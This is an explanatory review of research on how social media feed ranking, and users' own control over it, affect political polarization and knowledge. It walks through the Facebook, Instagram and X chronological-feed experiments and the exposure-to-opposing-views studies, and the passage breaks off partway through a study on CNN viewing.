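# User-Controlled and Algorithmic Curation of Political Content: Effects on Polarization and Knowledge

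## What counts as user-controlled or algorithmic curation, and how are its effects measured?

Curation of political content is the selection and ordering of the news, posts and commentary that reach a person. On social media, the platform does much of this through a *feed*, the stream of posts it shows each user. Users do some of it themselves when they follow sources, hide posts or change settings. *Algorithmic curation* is selection and ordering by a system that the platform designs, usually based on predictions of what the user will engage with. *User-controlled curation* follows the user's deliberate instructions. Researchers study both because either might push political opponents further apart or affect how well informed people are.

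### How a platform builds a ranked feed

The big platforms use much the same procedure, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). It starts with candidates, the posts the system could show a user at that moment. For accounts a user already follows, Instagram gathers their posts, removes those that break its rules, and runs a small, fast model to cut the rest to about 700, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* (2026). Suggested posts from other accounts come through a separate system. X, formerly Twitter, puts both kinds into one pool.

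The system then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each candidate post. X's May 2026 documentation for its "For You" feed lists fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The estimates come mostly from past behavior. Narayanan summarizes the method as predicting engagement from how similar users engaged with similar posts. If people with a similar record of clicks liked a certain senator's posts, the system will predict that this user will like them too, even if it has no data identifying the user as conservative.

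A weighted sum turns the predictions into one number per post:

score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a report −100. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and no chance of a report scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. An angry post about immigration with a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a comment and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35, so it ranks above the photo. Halving the weight on comments would put the photo ahead, 0.25 to 0.15. Real platforms make changes of this size and larger. According to leaked documents that Narayanan analyzed, Facebook weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like in 2018, but only 1.5 times as heavily by 2020.

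The last step is to sort posts by score, with some corrections. For instance, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, and Instagram tries to keep a mix of content types.

Platforms rank posts by engagement partly because it earns advertising money and partly because it is easy to measure. A feed immediately records whether a user reacted to a post, and no comparable signal exists for whether the post left the user better informed. But people click on things they would not ask for. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, distinguish users' *revealed* preferences, shown by their behavior, from their *stated* preferences, which they give when asked. User control is mostly an attempt to bring stated preferences into curation, since engagement ranking uses revealed ones.

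### Forms of user control, from weak to strong

Following an account is the oldest form of user control, but it is fairly weak on a ranked feed. It makes the account's posts eligible to appear but does not determine which of them appear near the top. It also does not keep other posts out. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026), Facebook also inserts suggestions from Pages and groups that the user may not follow.

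Meta's *User Control* (2026) lists an X in the corner of each Facebook post that removes the post and trains the system to deliver fewer like it. Users can't specify whether they objected to the topic, the author or the tone. Meta also lets users choose whether its apps recommend political content at all. This setting affects the amount of political content but not its *slant*, the left or right lean of an outlet or article.

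A stronger step is to switch to a *chronological feed*, which drops the predictions altogether and shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This feed is still not neutral, and Narayanan points out that "newest first" is itself a simple algorithm. DiResta and Kramer (2026) observe in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that whoever posts most often gets the most room. Reposts by followed accounts also bring in posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Few people read to the bottom, and Instagram reported that in 2016, before it began ranking, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. The posts they did see depended a good deal on when they opened the app.

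Sliders let users keep the ranking but change its priorities. The researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta built MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, with one set of sliders for where posts come from. In their example, followed accounts get 30% of the weight, posts that those accounts liked get 20%, authors and topics the user has liked before get 25%, and posts popular across the network get 25%. Raising one slider lowers the others. Other sliders set how much the ranking counts predicted engagement and constructiveness, and how it treats politics.

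Since 2026, users of some large platforms have also been able to instruct a feed in plain language. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced a tool that lets people tell Threads, Meta's rival to X, what they temporarily want to see more or less of. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook followed in October with a chatbot prompt for adding and removing interests. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the technical change in a June 2026 post that the Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces. Ranking systems had long stored posts as coordinates, with similar posts close together, but people couldn't interpret the coordinates. Language models can now name a cluster of posts, such as "men's fashion", and users can then ask for more or less of that topic.

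The strongest form of control is choosing a political perspective directly. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search tool that would find posts arguing for a position, against it, or neutrally about it. An AI assistant could go further with a *selectable perspective*, an openly labelled setting that lets a user choose the political viewpoint the system writes from. This setting would change the text itself, while all the other controls select among posts that people have already written.

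### Why the two kinds mix

In practice, few feeds are wholly user-controlled or wholly algorithmic. X suggests accounts to follow, so its algorithm may have partly shaped a user's list of followed accounts, and that list carries over when the user switches to a chronological feed. Instagram lets users edit the topics it uses to rank posts, but the initial list comes from their past activity, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. User requests can also affect algorithmic ranking. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* reports that someone who asks Threads for more posts on a subject and engages with many of them also trains the main ranking to keep showing them.

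A *default* is the setting a user has until they change it. Cheng and colleagues expect few people to switch ranking systems unless they see a clear benefit. If that is right, a platform that offers many controls may still do nearly all the curating.

Experiments can partly separate the effects of user control from those of algorithmic curation by changing one at a time. If a researcher changes the ranking but leaves people's follows as they were, any resulting difference comes from the ranking, regardless of how people came to follow those accounts. If the researcher gives people a new control and changes nothing else, the difference comes from offering that control, including any effect its use has on what the algorithm later selects.

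### Two opposite worries

The best-known fear about algorithmic curation is the *filter bubble*, a phrase from the activist Eli Pariser's 2011 book of that name. Pariser noticed that conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed, and thought this was because he clicked more often on links from liberals. He feared a loop in which a user clicks on agreeable posts, the system predicts more such clicks and shows more such posts, and the user gets fewer chances to click on anything else. The user does not ask for this filtering and cannot see what it removes.

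The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, often mentioned alongside Pariser, worried instead that people would do the same thing to themselves if given the means. In *Republic.com* (2001), he imagined a "Daily Me", a newspaper that each reader designs to taste, and in *#Republic* (2017) he extended the argument to social media. He argued that citizens of a democracy need to encounter material they did not choose, and that like-minded people who talk mainly to one another tend to end up with more extreme views. Milli and colleagues raise a modern version of this concern, that a feed giving people what they say they want might be less hostile but also more one-sided.

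Giving users more control should help if the loop is the problem, but it should make matters worse if the problem is people's own taste. In that case, an algorithm that adds posts they didn't request is a safeguard.

Both arguments, however, assume that curation narrows what people see, and that what people see changes what they know or what they think of their opponents. The first assumption could be true without the second. A broad feed could also do damage, because a ranking that rewards comments may well pick out infuriating posts from the other side. Researchers therefore have to measure attitudes directly rather than infer them from exposure.

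### What researchers measure

Exposure is what appears on a person's screen. Researchers can measure it using platform records or a browser extension that logs the posts displayed. A typical measure is the share of posts from *like-minded sources*, meaning people or outlets whose politics match the user's own. To calculate it, researchers have to judge political lean. Milli and colleagues, for example, had readers rate each political tweet on a five-step scale from far left to far right.

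*Affective polarization* is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Researchers usually measure it with a *feeling thermometer*, on which 0 means very cold, 50 neutral and 100 very warm. If a person rates their own party 75 and the other party 25, the gap is 50 degrees. If a treatment changes those ratings to 74.3 and 25.8, the gap becomes 48.5, so the treatment has reduced affective polarization by 1.5 degrees.

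In this case 0.8 of the 1.5 degrees comes from warming toward opponents and 0.7 from cooling toward one's own side. Ratings of 73.5 and 25 would give the same gap with no warming toward opponents, so it helps to look at each rating separately. Some researchers also combine the thermometer with other questions. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) also ask how comfortable people are, from 1 to 7, with having friends in each party, and average the comfort gap and the thermometer gap into an index.

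*Issue polarization* is how far apart people's positions on policies are. Researchers measure it by asking survey respondents how much they agree with particular proposals. If Democrats average 2.5 and Republicans 5.5 on a seven-point question about border enforcement, the distance is 3 points. That distance can stay the same while Democrats and Republicans come to dislike each other more or less, so a result for one kind of polarization does not establish the same result for the other.

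*Political knowledge* is the share of factual questions about politics or recent news that a person answers correctly. Stray and colleagues take five leading political headlines from the weeks before a survey, alter two to make them false, and ask respondents which events happened, allowing "unsure" as an answer. This quiz is quick and current, but it is coarse because each answer changes the score by 20 percentage points. A person can also recognize a headline without understanding the story.

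### How an experiment turns answers into an effect

People who choose a chronological feed probably differ from people who do not. They may follow politics more closely or trust the platform less, so a simple comparison of the two groups would confuse the effect of the feed with existing differences between users. *Random assignment* addresses this by using chance to decide who gets which feed. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is due to either the feed or chance.

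People in an experiment don't always keep the feed they are assigned. Suppose a researcher gives 1,000 people a new feed and 400 of them switch back on the first day. The thermometer gap falls by 2.5 degrees for the 600 who keep it and doesn't change for the others. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average difference between everyone assigned to the treatment and everyone not assigned to it, which here is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 degrees. Dropping the 400 would give a larger but less reliable estimate, because the people who kept the new feed may be unusual, and the researcher can't tell which people in the control group would also have kept it. The intention-to-treat effect also shows what happens when a platform makes the change and people respond as they please. A user-controlled tool that only a few people open will have an intention-to-treat effect close to zero, even if it works well for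 them.

Degrees, policy scales and quiz scores are not directly comparable, so researchers often divide an effect by the outcome's *standard deviation* (SD), its typical spread, usually in the control group. If thermometer gaps have an SD of 40 degrees, a reduction of 1.5 degrees is about 0.04 SD. On a knowledge quiz with an SD of 25 percentage points, 0.04 SD is one more correct answer in every hundred.

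Many experiments on feeds end in a *null result*, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. How informative a null result is depends on its *confidence interval*, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose two experiments each find that a treatment cut the gap by 0.2 degrees, again with an SD of 40. With 1,000 people per group, the 95% interval runs from a cut of 3.7 degrees to a rise of 3.3. With 20,000 per group, it runs from a cut of 1.0 to a rise of 0.6. Both results are null, but only the larger experiment gives good reason to doubt that the treatment cut the gap by 1.5 degrees. Even that conclusion applies only to the people in the experiment, over the weeks it lasted, while the rest of society kept its old feeds.

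## What happens when a feed's ranking algorithm is turned off or on?

If engagement ranking pushes political opponents apart, replacing it with a chronological feed should undo some of the damage. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked internal company documents in 2021, is among those who have suggested this remedy, according to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*. Two teams have tested it on real users and then surveyed their attitudes, one on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and the other on X in 2023. The X team also moved people from a chronological feed to the ranked one, and the results differed from those of the opposite switch.

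### Three months without ranking on Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, ran their experiment around the 2020 US presidential election, as part of a collaboration between academics and Meta. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor findings, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration from outside, thought Meta still shaped the agenda enough to limit the researchers' independence, but he judged the studies rigorous (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

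In August 2020, invitations to join an experiment appeared at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). They were randomly assigned to keep the usual ranking or see the newest posts first from late September to late December.

People on the chronological feed used the platforms much less. The volunteers were already heavy users, and those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average US user. The chronological group spent 37% more than the average user, which is about a fifth less time than the ranked group. They spent some of the freed time on TikTok and YouTube, where Iyer reports increases of 36% and 20%, or about 2.2 and 5.6 hours over the whole study.

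The mix of posts changed too. The table gives each type's average share of the feed and its relative change on the chronological feed, based on published figures from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics.

| Type of content | Facebook: share of feed | Facebook: change | Instagram: share of feed | Instagram: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
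| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

So Facebook's ranking showed users less political content, less from unreliable sources, and more rude posts than the chronological feed did. It also showed them more from like-minded sources (53.7% of posts, against 48.1% on the chronological feed) and more from the other side (20.7% against 18.7%), so the difference is not simply a filter bubble. The chronological feed had less of both because it gave more space to moderate friends and to pages with mixed audiences. But for political content, ranking reduced exposure to like-minded sources, according to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, which cites the supplement to Guess and colleagues' paper.

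Guess and colleagues predicted that the chronological feed would reduce affective and issue polarization and leave people knowing less about the campaign and the news. They found no significant difference in either kind of polarization, in knowledge or in turnout. The null result for affective polarization is also precise. Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, examined this experiment together with two others that changed Facebook feeds during the same election. His *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect on affective polarization at less than 0.03 SD, or less than 1.2 degrees if thermometer gaps have an SD of 40 degrees. This bound does not cover knowledge.

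The content of a feed may still have an effect. A chronological feed changes several things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Less incivility could soften feelings toward the other party, while more political and untrustworthy posts could harden them. Participants may also have found similar material elsewhere. Neil Malhotra, one of the lead authors, suggests in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that users who find a feed less engaging might turn to cable TV or other internet forums. Participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, so ranking still helped determine which posts those friends saw and passed on.

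### The comparison feed changed during the study

The control group's feed, the baseline for the experiment, changed during the study. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that readers could therefore mistake an emergency setting for Facebook's normal behavior.

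Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset, which counts views of news links, to see whether the changes mattered. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24% in a period that began around election day and overlapped with the experiment. For comparison, the ranked feed in Guess and colleagues' study had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could explain roughly half of that gap. This assumes that they caused the entire 24% drop, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, untrustworthy sources would have made up about 3.4% of the ranked feed instead of 2.6%, compared with 4.4% of the chronological feed. The ranked feed's share would still have been lower, but by about 22%.

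The true correction could be smaller or larger. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for factual accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with two or more reports against them. The periods also don't match exactly, and a surge of election rumors may have affected the estimated drop.

Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, and Malhotra told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the research applies only to the algorithms of fall 2020. These caveats are a fair answer to anyone who generalizes too far, but not to the complaint about disclosure, because readers of the paper had no way of knowing that the comparison feed had changed partway through. The dispute has continued with *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which responds to two other researchers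 from the collaboration and argues that the omission raises fundamental questions about the reliability of the data.

The criticism also applies to the polarization result. If the emergency ranking was calmer than the usual one, comparing the chronological feed with the normal algorithm might have shown a bigger difference. But there is some reason to doubt that unreliable sources would have caused that difference. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, describes a later paper from the same collaboration, in which researchers removed untrustworthy sources from live feeds and found no measurable change in beliefs. That study also concerns the 2020 election, however, so the emergency changes may have affected it too.

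### Switching X's algorithm in both directions

In 2023, X let users choose between its ranked "For you" feed and a chronological feed, "Following". This choice allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, to run a two-way experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they already used. Of these users, 76% were on the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one.

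The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and paid them a small amount to stay on it and return for a second survey. The final sample had 4,965 people, of whom 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans. About 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

This gives two comparisons. Comparing people who were switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with those who stayed on the chronological feed gives the effect of turning the algorithm on, and the reverse comparison, among people who started on the algorithmic feed, gives the effect of turning it off. The table shows both as intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations. For political attitudes, a positive number means a more conservative position.

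| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
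| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |

The 0.12 SD shift in the combined index has a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.21. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 19.6% of those who stayed there called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm. In the same two groups, 33.4% and 40.9% had negative views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

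Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and the sample was large enough to detect one. About 3,760 participants had started on the ranked feed, three times as many as had started on the chronological one. The published statistics imply a 95% interval for the combined index of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A leftward shift of 0.12, equal and opposite to the effect of switching on, lies well outside that interval.

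As on Facebook, affective polarization did not change. But the algorithm may have widened the gap between Democrats and everyone else on some issues, because the shift in attitudes appears to come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to test differences between such groups reliably. They also didn't measure political knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether people who switched feeds became better or worse informed.

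The rightward shift is not necessarily a general property of ranking. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's ranking favored right-wing content well before the sale. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that a system built to maximize engagement amplifies whatever political content is already attracting engagement. That content might lean left in another country.

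### What the two timelines on X contained

To find out what might have influenced participants, Gauthier and colleagues offered them a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting. A language model then labelled the posts. The largest difference was in posts from news organizations, which made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the ranked one. Ranking raised the share of posts from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. It also raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, a larger increase than for liberal posts, which rose from 32.0% to 33.0%.

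Ranking on X raised the share of political posts overall, whereas ranking on Facebook in 2020 lowered it. This difference alone is a reason not to expect turning off "the algorithm" to have the same political effect on both platforms.

In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) independently audited X's two timelines in late 2023. Their browser extension recorded what 243 US users saw during an ordinary week. It then restricted each user to one timeline for a week and the other for the next, which let the researchers compare each person's experience of both. Like Gauthier and colleagues, they found much less news under ranking. Links to news outlets appeared in 3.26% of the tweets people saw in the chronological week and 0.94% of those they saw in the ranked week.

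The news that remained on the ranked timeline was less like-minded and came from sources closer to the political center. Wang and colleagues measured like-mindedness by multiplying each user's ideology, from −3 (extremely liberal) to +3 (extremely conservative), by the outlet's slant, from −42 to +42. A link to the New York Times, which scores −8.13, counts as +24.4 for an extremely liberal user and −8.1 for a slightly conservative one. The average was 2.8 points higher in the chronological week, and news sources were 1.2 points further from the center. Both differences were statistically significant but modest. The paper's abstract also describes the ranked news as slightly more reliable, but the test in its results section found no significant difference.

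The ranked timeline could have both milder news and more activists because Wang and colleagues scored only links to rated news outlets, a tiny part of either timeline. An activist's angry post with no link did not count. Milli and colleagues looked at whole tweets, comparing the top ten from each timeline for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The ranked tweets expressed more hostility toward the other political side, and readers said those tweets made them feel worse about that side. Together, the three audits describe a ranked timeline with scarcer, less partisan news and more combative political commentary.

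Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content that Democrats saw on the ranked feed, compared with 5.4% on the chronological one, which does not quite fit the filter bubble that Pariser feared. However, ranking did show people more activists' posts from their own side. Choosing which accounts to follow did not guarantee variety either, since the chronological timeline had more like-minded news than the ranked feed.

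Users barely noticed the difference in quality. Wang and colleagues found that satisfaction, trust in the news and its perceived credibility did not differ significantly between the two weeks. This may be partly because users also see tweets outside their timelines. In the ordinary week, two-thirds of the tweets participants saw came from elsewhere on X, such as profile pages, and choosing a different timeline does not change those.

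### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. It shows users posts from activists they don't yet follow, and some users then follow those activists. The list of followed accounts carries over to a chronological feed, so these users keep seeing the activists' posts after the algorithm is turned off.

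There is evidence for each of the early steps. The researchers obtained lists of followed accounts for 2,387 participants. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed any conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The tendency to follow conservative activists rose by 0.18 SD among those who switched. The algorithm had no significant effect on how many followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

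These choices also changed the chronological feed. The browser extension could save a person's chronological posts even if they had used the ranked feed during the experiment. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people newly exposed to the algorithm than for those who had stayed off it. The interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, but posts collected before the experiment showed no such difference between the groups.

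For people who started on the ranked feed, switching it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. Their feeds showed more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but the conservative share of the feed did not fall significantly. Switching the algorithm on raised the conservative share by 0.35 SD. The two switches may have had different political effects partly because they did not change feed content in opposite ways. The comparison of feed content included only 599 people, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

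There is less evidence for the last step, from following accounts to lasting attitudes. No participant went from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back, with a survey at each stage. The experiment also randomized which feed users saw, not which accounts they followed, so it could not isolate how much of the attitude shift came from new follows. Most newly exposed users still followed no conservative account at the end. The posts the algorithm inserted directly may have caused most of the shift during the seven weeks, and new follows may matter mainly afterward.

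### Were the chronological users simply different?

The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the two groups of users. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on comes entirely from the 24% who had deliberately left X's default. Perhaps these people are easier to influence, or react differently to unfamiliar posts, and the algorithm would never have had the same effect on the other 76%.

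Users of the chronological feed were slightly older on average than users of the ranked feed, and more of them had a college education (63% against 56%). They also used X more often, and more of them used it for serious news (73% against 68%). Gauthier and colleagues tested whether these differences could explain the asymmetry. They reweighted the participants so that each group matched the other's demographic profile, and the asymmetry remained. They then used the background data to predict how likely each person was to have chosen the chronological feed. People with a high predicted likelihood did not respond differently from other people, and the response depended instead on which feed they had actually been using.

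These checks are evidence against age, education and similar traits as explanations, but much weaker evidence against anything the survey didn't measure. Many educated, frequent users never change a default, so being demographically similar to people who use a chronological feed is a poor indicator of the disposition that leads someone to look for the setting. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this, and name autonomy and a desire for control as traits that could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to new content.

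The evidence on followed accounts gives some support to the idea that the effect persists, because the algorithm changed which accounts people followed, and that change outlasts it. But this evidence doesn't rule out a difference between the groups, and both explanations may be partly true. A better test would move chronological users onto the ranked feed, return a random half of them after two months and survey everyone again later. If the returning half kept their new opinions, that would show that the effect persists, at least among users who started on the chronological feed.

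### What an off switch measures

An experiment that switches an algorithm off measures how people change when ranking stops. This matches the effect of having had ranking only if that effect wears off once ranking stops. Suppose a ranked feed moves every new user 0.12 SD to the right within two months, and the shift persists even without ranking. A researcher who later switches half of them to a chronological feed will find both halves still 0.12 SD to the right of where they started, and will report a difference of zero. That result would be accurate, but it would not show that the algorithm never had an effect.

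Guess and colleagues' experiment has this limitation because it moved people off Facebook's and Instagram's default ranking but moved nobody onto it. Its results therefore can't rule out effects from earlier years of using the ranking. They aren't evidence of such effects either, and the X result is a poor basis for assuming them because X's ranking treated politics so differently from Facebook's and Instagram's.

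The estimates from turning the algorithm off are the right ones for predicting what would happen if a platform moved its existing users to a chronological feed for a few months. Based on both experiments, users would see different content, but their feelings about the other party would change very little. On Facebook and Instagram, they would probably also spend less time on the platform. The estimate from turning the algorithm on matters more when a platform moves people who chose their own feed back to its default, which was the change that shifted opinions on X.

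Neither experiment shows what would happen if a platform turned ranking off for everyone, because when a few thousand readers leave the ranked feed, activists and news outlets keep writing for the millions who remain. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a debate as a whole, and in that model a chronological feed consistently reduces segregation. This is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that affective polarization did not change, since the segregation measure describes how people's discussion is structured, not their feelings.

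## Does seeing fewer like-minded sources, or more opposing ones, change political attitudes?

Turning off ranking changes a feed's politics, tone and reliability at once. Other researchers have tried to change mainly the political side of people's sources. One team reduced like-minded sources on Facebook, three others added opposing sources on Twitter, Facebook and television, and a fifth changed the political slant of recommendations on a copy of YouTube. Most of these changes had little or no effect on people's attitudes. In the two clearest exceptions, Republicans who followed a liberal account on Twitter became more conservative, and Fox News viewers who watched CNN became more critical of Donald Trump.

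### Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how one-sided Facebook was for all its active adult users in the US. A Meta system scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and gave each Page or group its audience's average score. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, and those at 0.6 or above as conservative.

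By this measure, the median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. Echo chambers exist on Facebook, but most users aren't in one. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, while a slightly larger group got less than a quarter from them.

Most of this like-minded material isn't political, either. The system scores the source of a post, not its content, so a conservative cousin's baby photos count as like-minded content for a conservative user. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

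The experiment was part of the same collaboration with Meta as Guess and colleagues' test of the chronological feed, and covered the same three months around the 2020 election. The researchers randomly assigned half of the 23,377 volunteers to a feed that ranked all content from like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower. They lowered it as far as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty.

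| Source of posts | Usual feed | Feed with fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The average person saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. Posts from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposing replaced more of the missing posts than those from opposing sources did, because a feed draws mostly on accounts that people already follow, and few of those are on the other side. The new feed also had a slightly smaller share of uncivil posts (2.81% compared with 3.15%) and a smaller share from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation (0.55% compared with 0.76%).

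People partly resisted the change. Compared with the control group, they were more likely to react to or comment on each like-minded post they did see, and less likely to engage with each opposing one.

After the election, with the new feed still in place, Nyhan and colleagues compared the groups on eight sets of attitudes chosen in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity, issue positions and belief in false claims. They found no measurable effect on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. The largest estimate, a nonsignificant 0.056 SD, was toward a closer match between people's ideology and their votes and views of candidates, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect. None of the 272 estimates for particular groups, such as strong ideologues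 and people whose feeds had been especially one-sided, was significant.

This null result therefore covers both feelings toward the parties and policy views. Meta's emergency ranking changes also overlapped with this experiment, but that matters less here because both groups kept a ranked feed. A more important limit is that the researchers only reduced like-minded content. They thought increasing it would be unethical, and they note that an increase might raise polarization more than a reduction lowers it.

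### More opposing voices on Twitter

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested the effect of adding opposing views. In October 2017, they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random group $11 to follow a bot, an automated account, that would retweet 24 messages a day for a month, without telling them what the messages would be about. Democrats got a bot that retweeted conservatives, and Republicans got one that retweeted liberals. The messages came from elected officials, opinion leaders, media organizations and nonprofit groups.

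Of those Bail and colleagues invited to follow the bot, 64.9% of Democrats and 57.2% of Republicans agreed. To check that people were reading the tweets, the researchers paid up to $18 more for weekly quizzes on them. One question was which animal had appeared in a picture that the bot posted twice a day and deleted just before the quiz. About half of the followers could name the animal.

The outcome was people's ratings of ten policy statements on a seven-point scale. Republicans assigned to the liberal bot became 0.12 points (about 0.11 SD) more conservative than Republicans in the control group. The published statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.21 points. Democrats assigned to the conservative bot became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from zero. These results concern policy views and don't establish whether anyone came to dislike the other party more.

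Bail and colleagues also give a much larger figure, 0.60 points, for Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. This is weak evidence that people who read more tweets reacted more strongly, partly because only 53 Republicans met this standard. The calculation also attributes the entire difference between the groups to the people who complied. A stricter definition of compliance divides the same difference among fewer people, which automatically raises the estimate.

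### Opposing news on Facebook and television

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, studied exposure to opposing views through news outlets rather than politicians and commentators. In early 2018, he recruited more than 37,000 US Facebook users and offered some of them liberal outlets to follow, others conservative outlets, and a control group none. People could decline the offer, and nobody paid them to read anything. About two months later, Levy surveyed those who were still taking part.

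The offers changed which news sites people visited. People offered opposing outlets also felt less negative toward the other party, with affective polarization about 0.03 standard deviations lower than among people offered like-minded outlets. But Levy found no evidence that the outlets changed political opinions. This pattern is almost the reverse of the Twitter result.

Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm partly undid people's choices. Liberals who followed MSNBC saw more of its posts than liberals who followed Fox News saw of Fox's, according to an American Economic Association article about the experiment. Levy concluded that algorithms may increase polarization by limiting exposure to opposing news. He based this on two findings, that the algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets and that following such outlets reduced hostility, but he did not randomize the ranking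 itself. Nyhan and colleagues later changed the ranking, and affective polarization didn't change. Both results could be right, since most of the additional posts in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment weren't news.

Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested a much larger dose of opposing media in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and hardly any CNN or MSNBC (interview with Picot, *Priority Theme Spotlight*). The 763 participants watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% identified as Republican (CJR, *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable*, 2022).

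All 763 had said they were willing to watch CNN for pay. The researchers chose about 40% at random and offered them $15 an hour to watch it on weekday evenings for four weeks in September 2020, paying only those who passed quizzes on the programs. Those people watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week and watched less Fox, so the experiment both added an opposing source and reduced exposure to a like-minded one.

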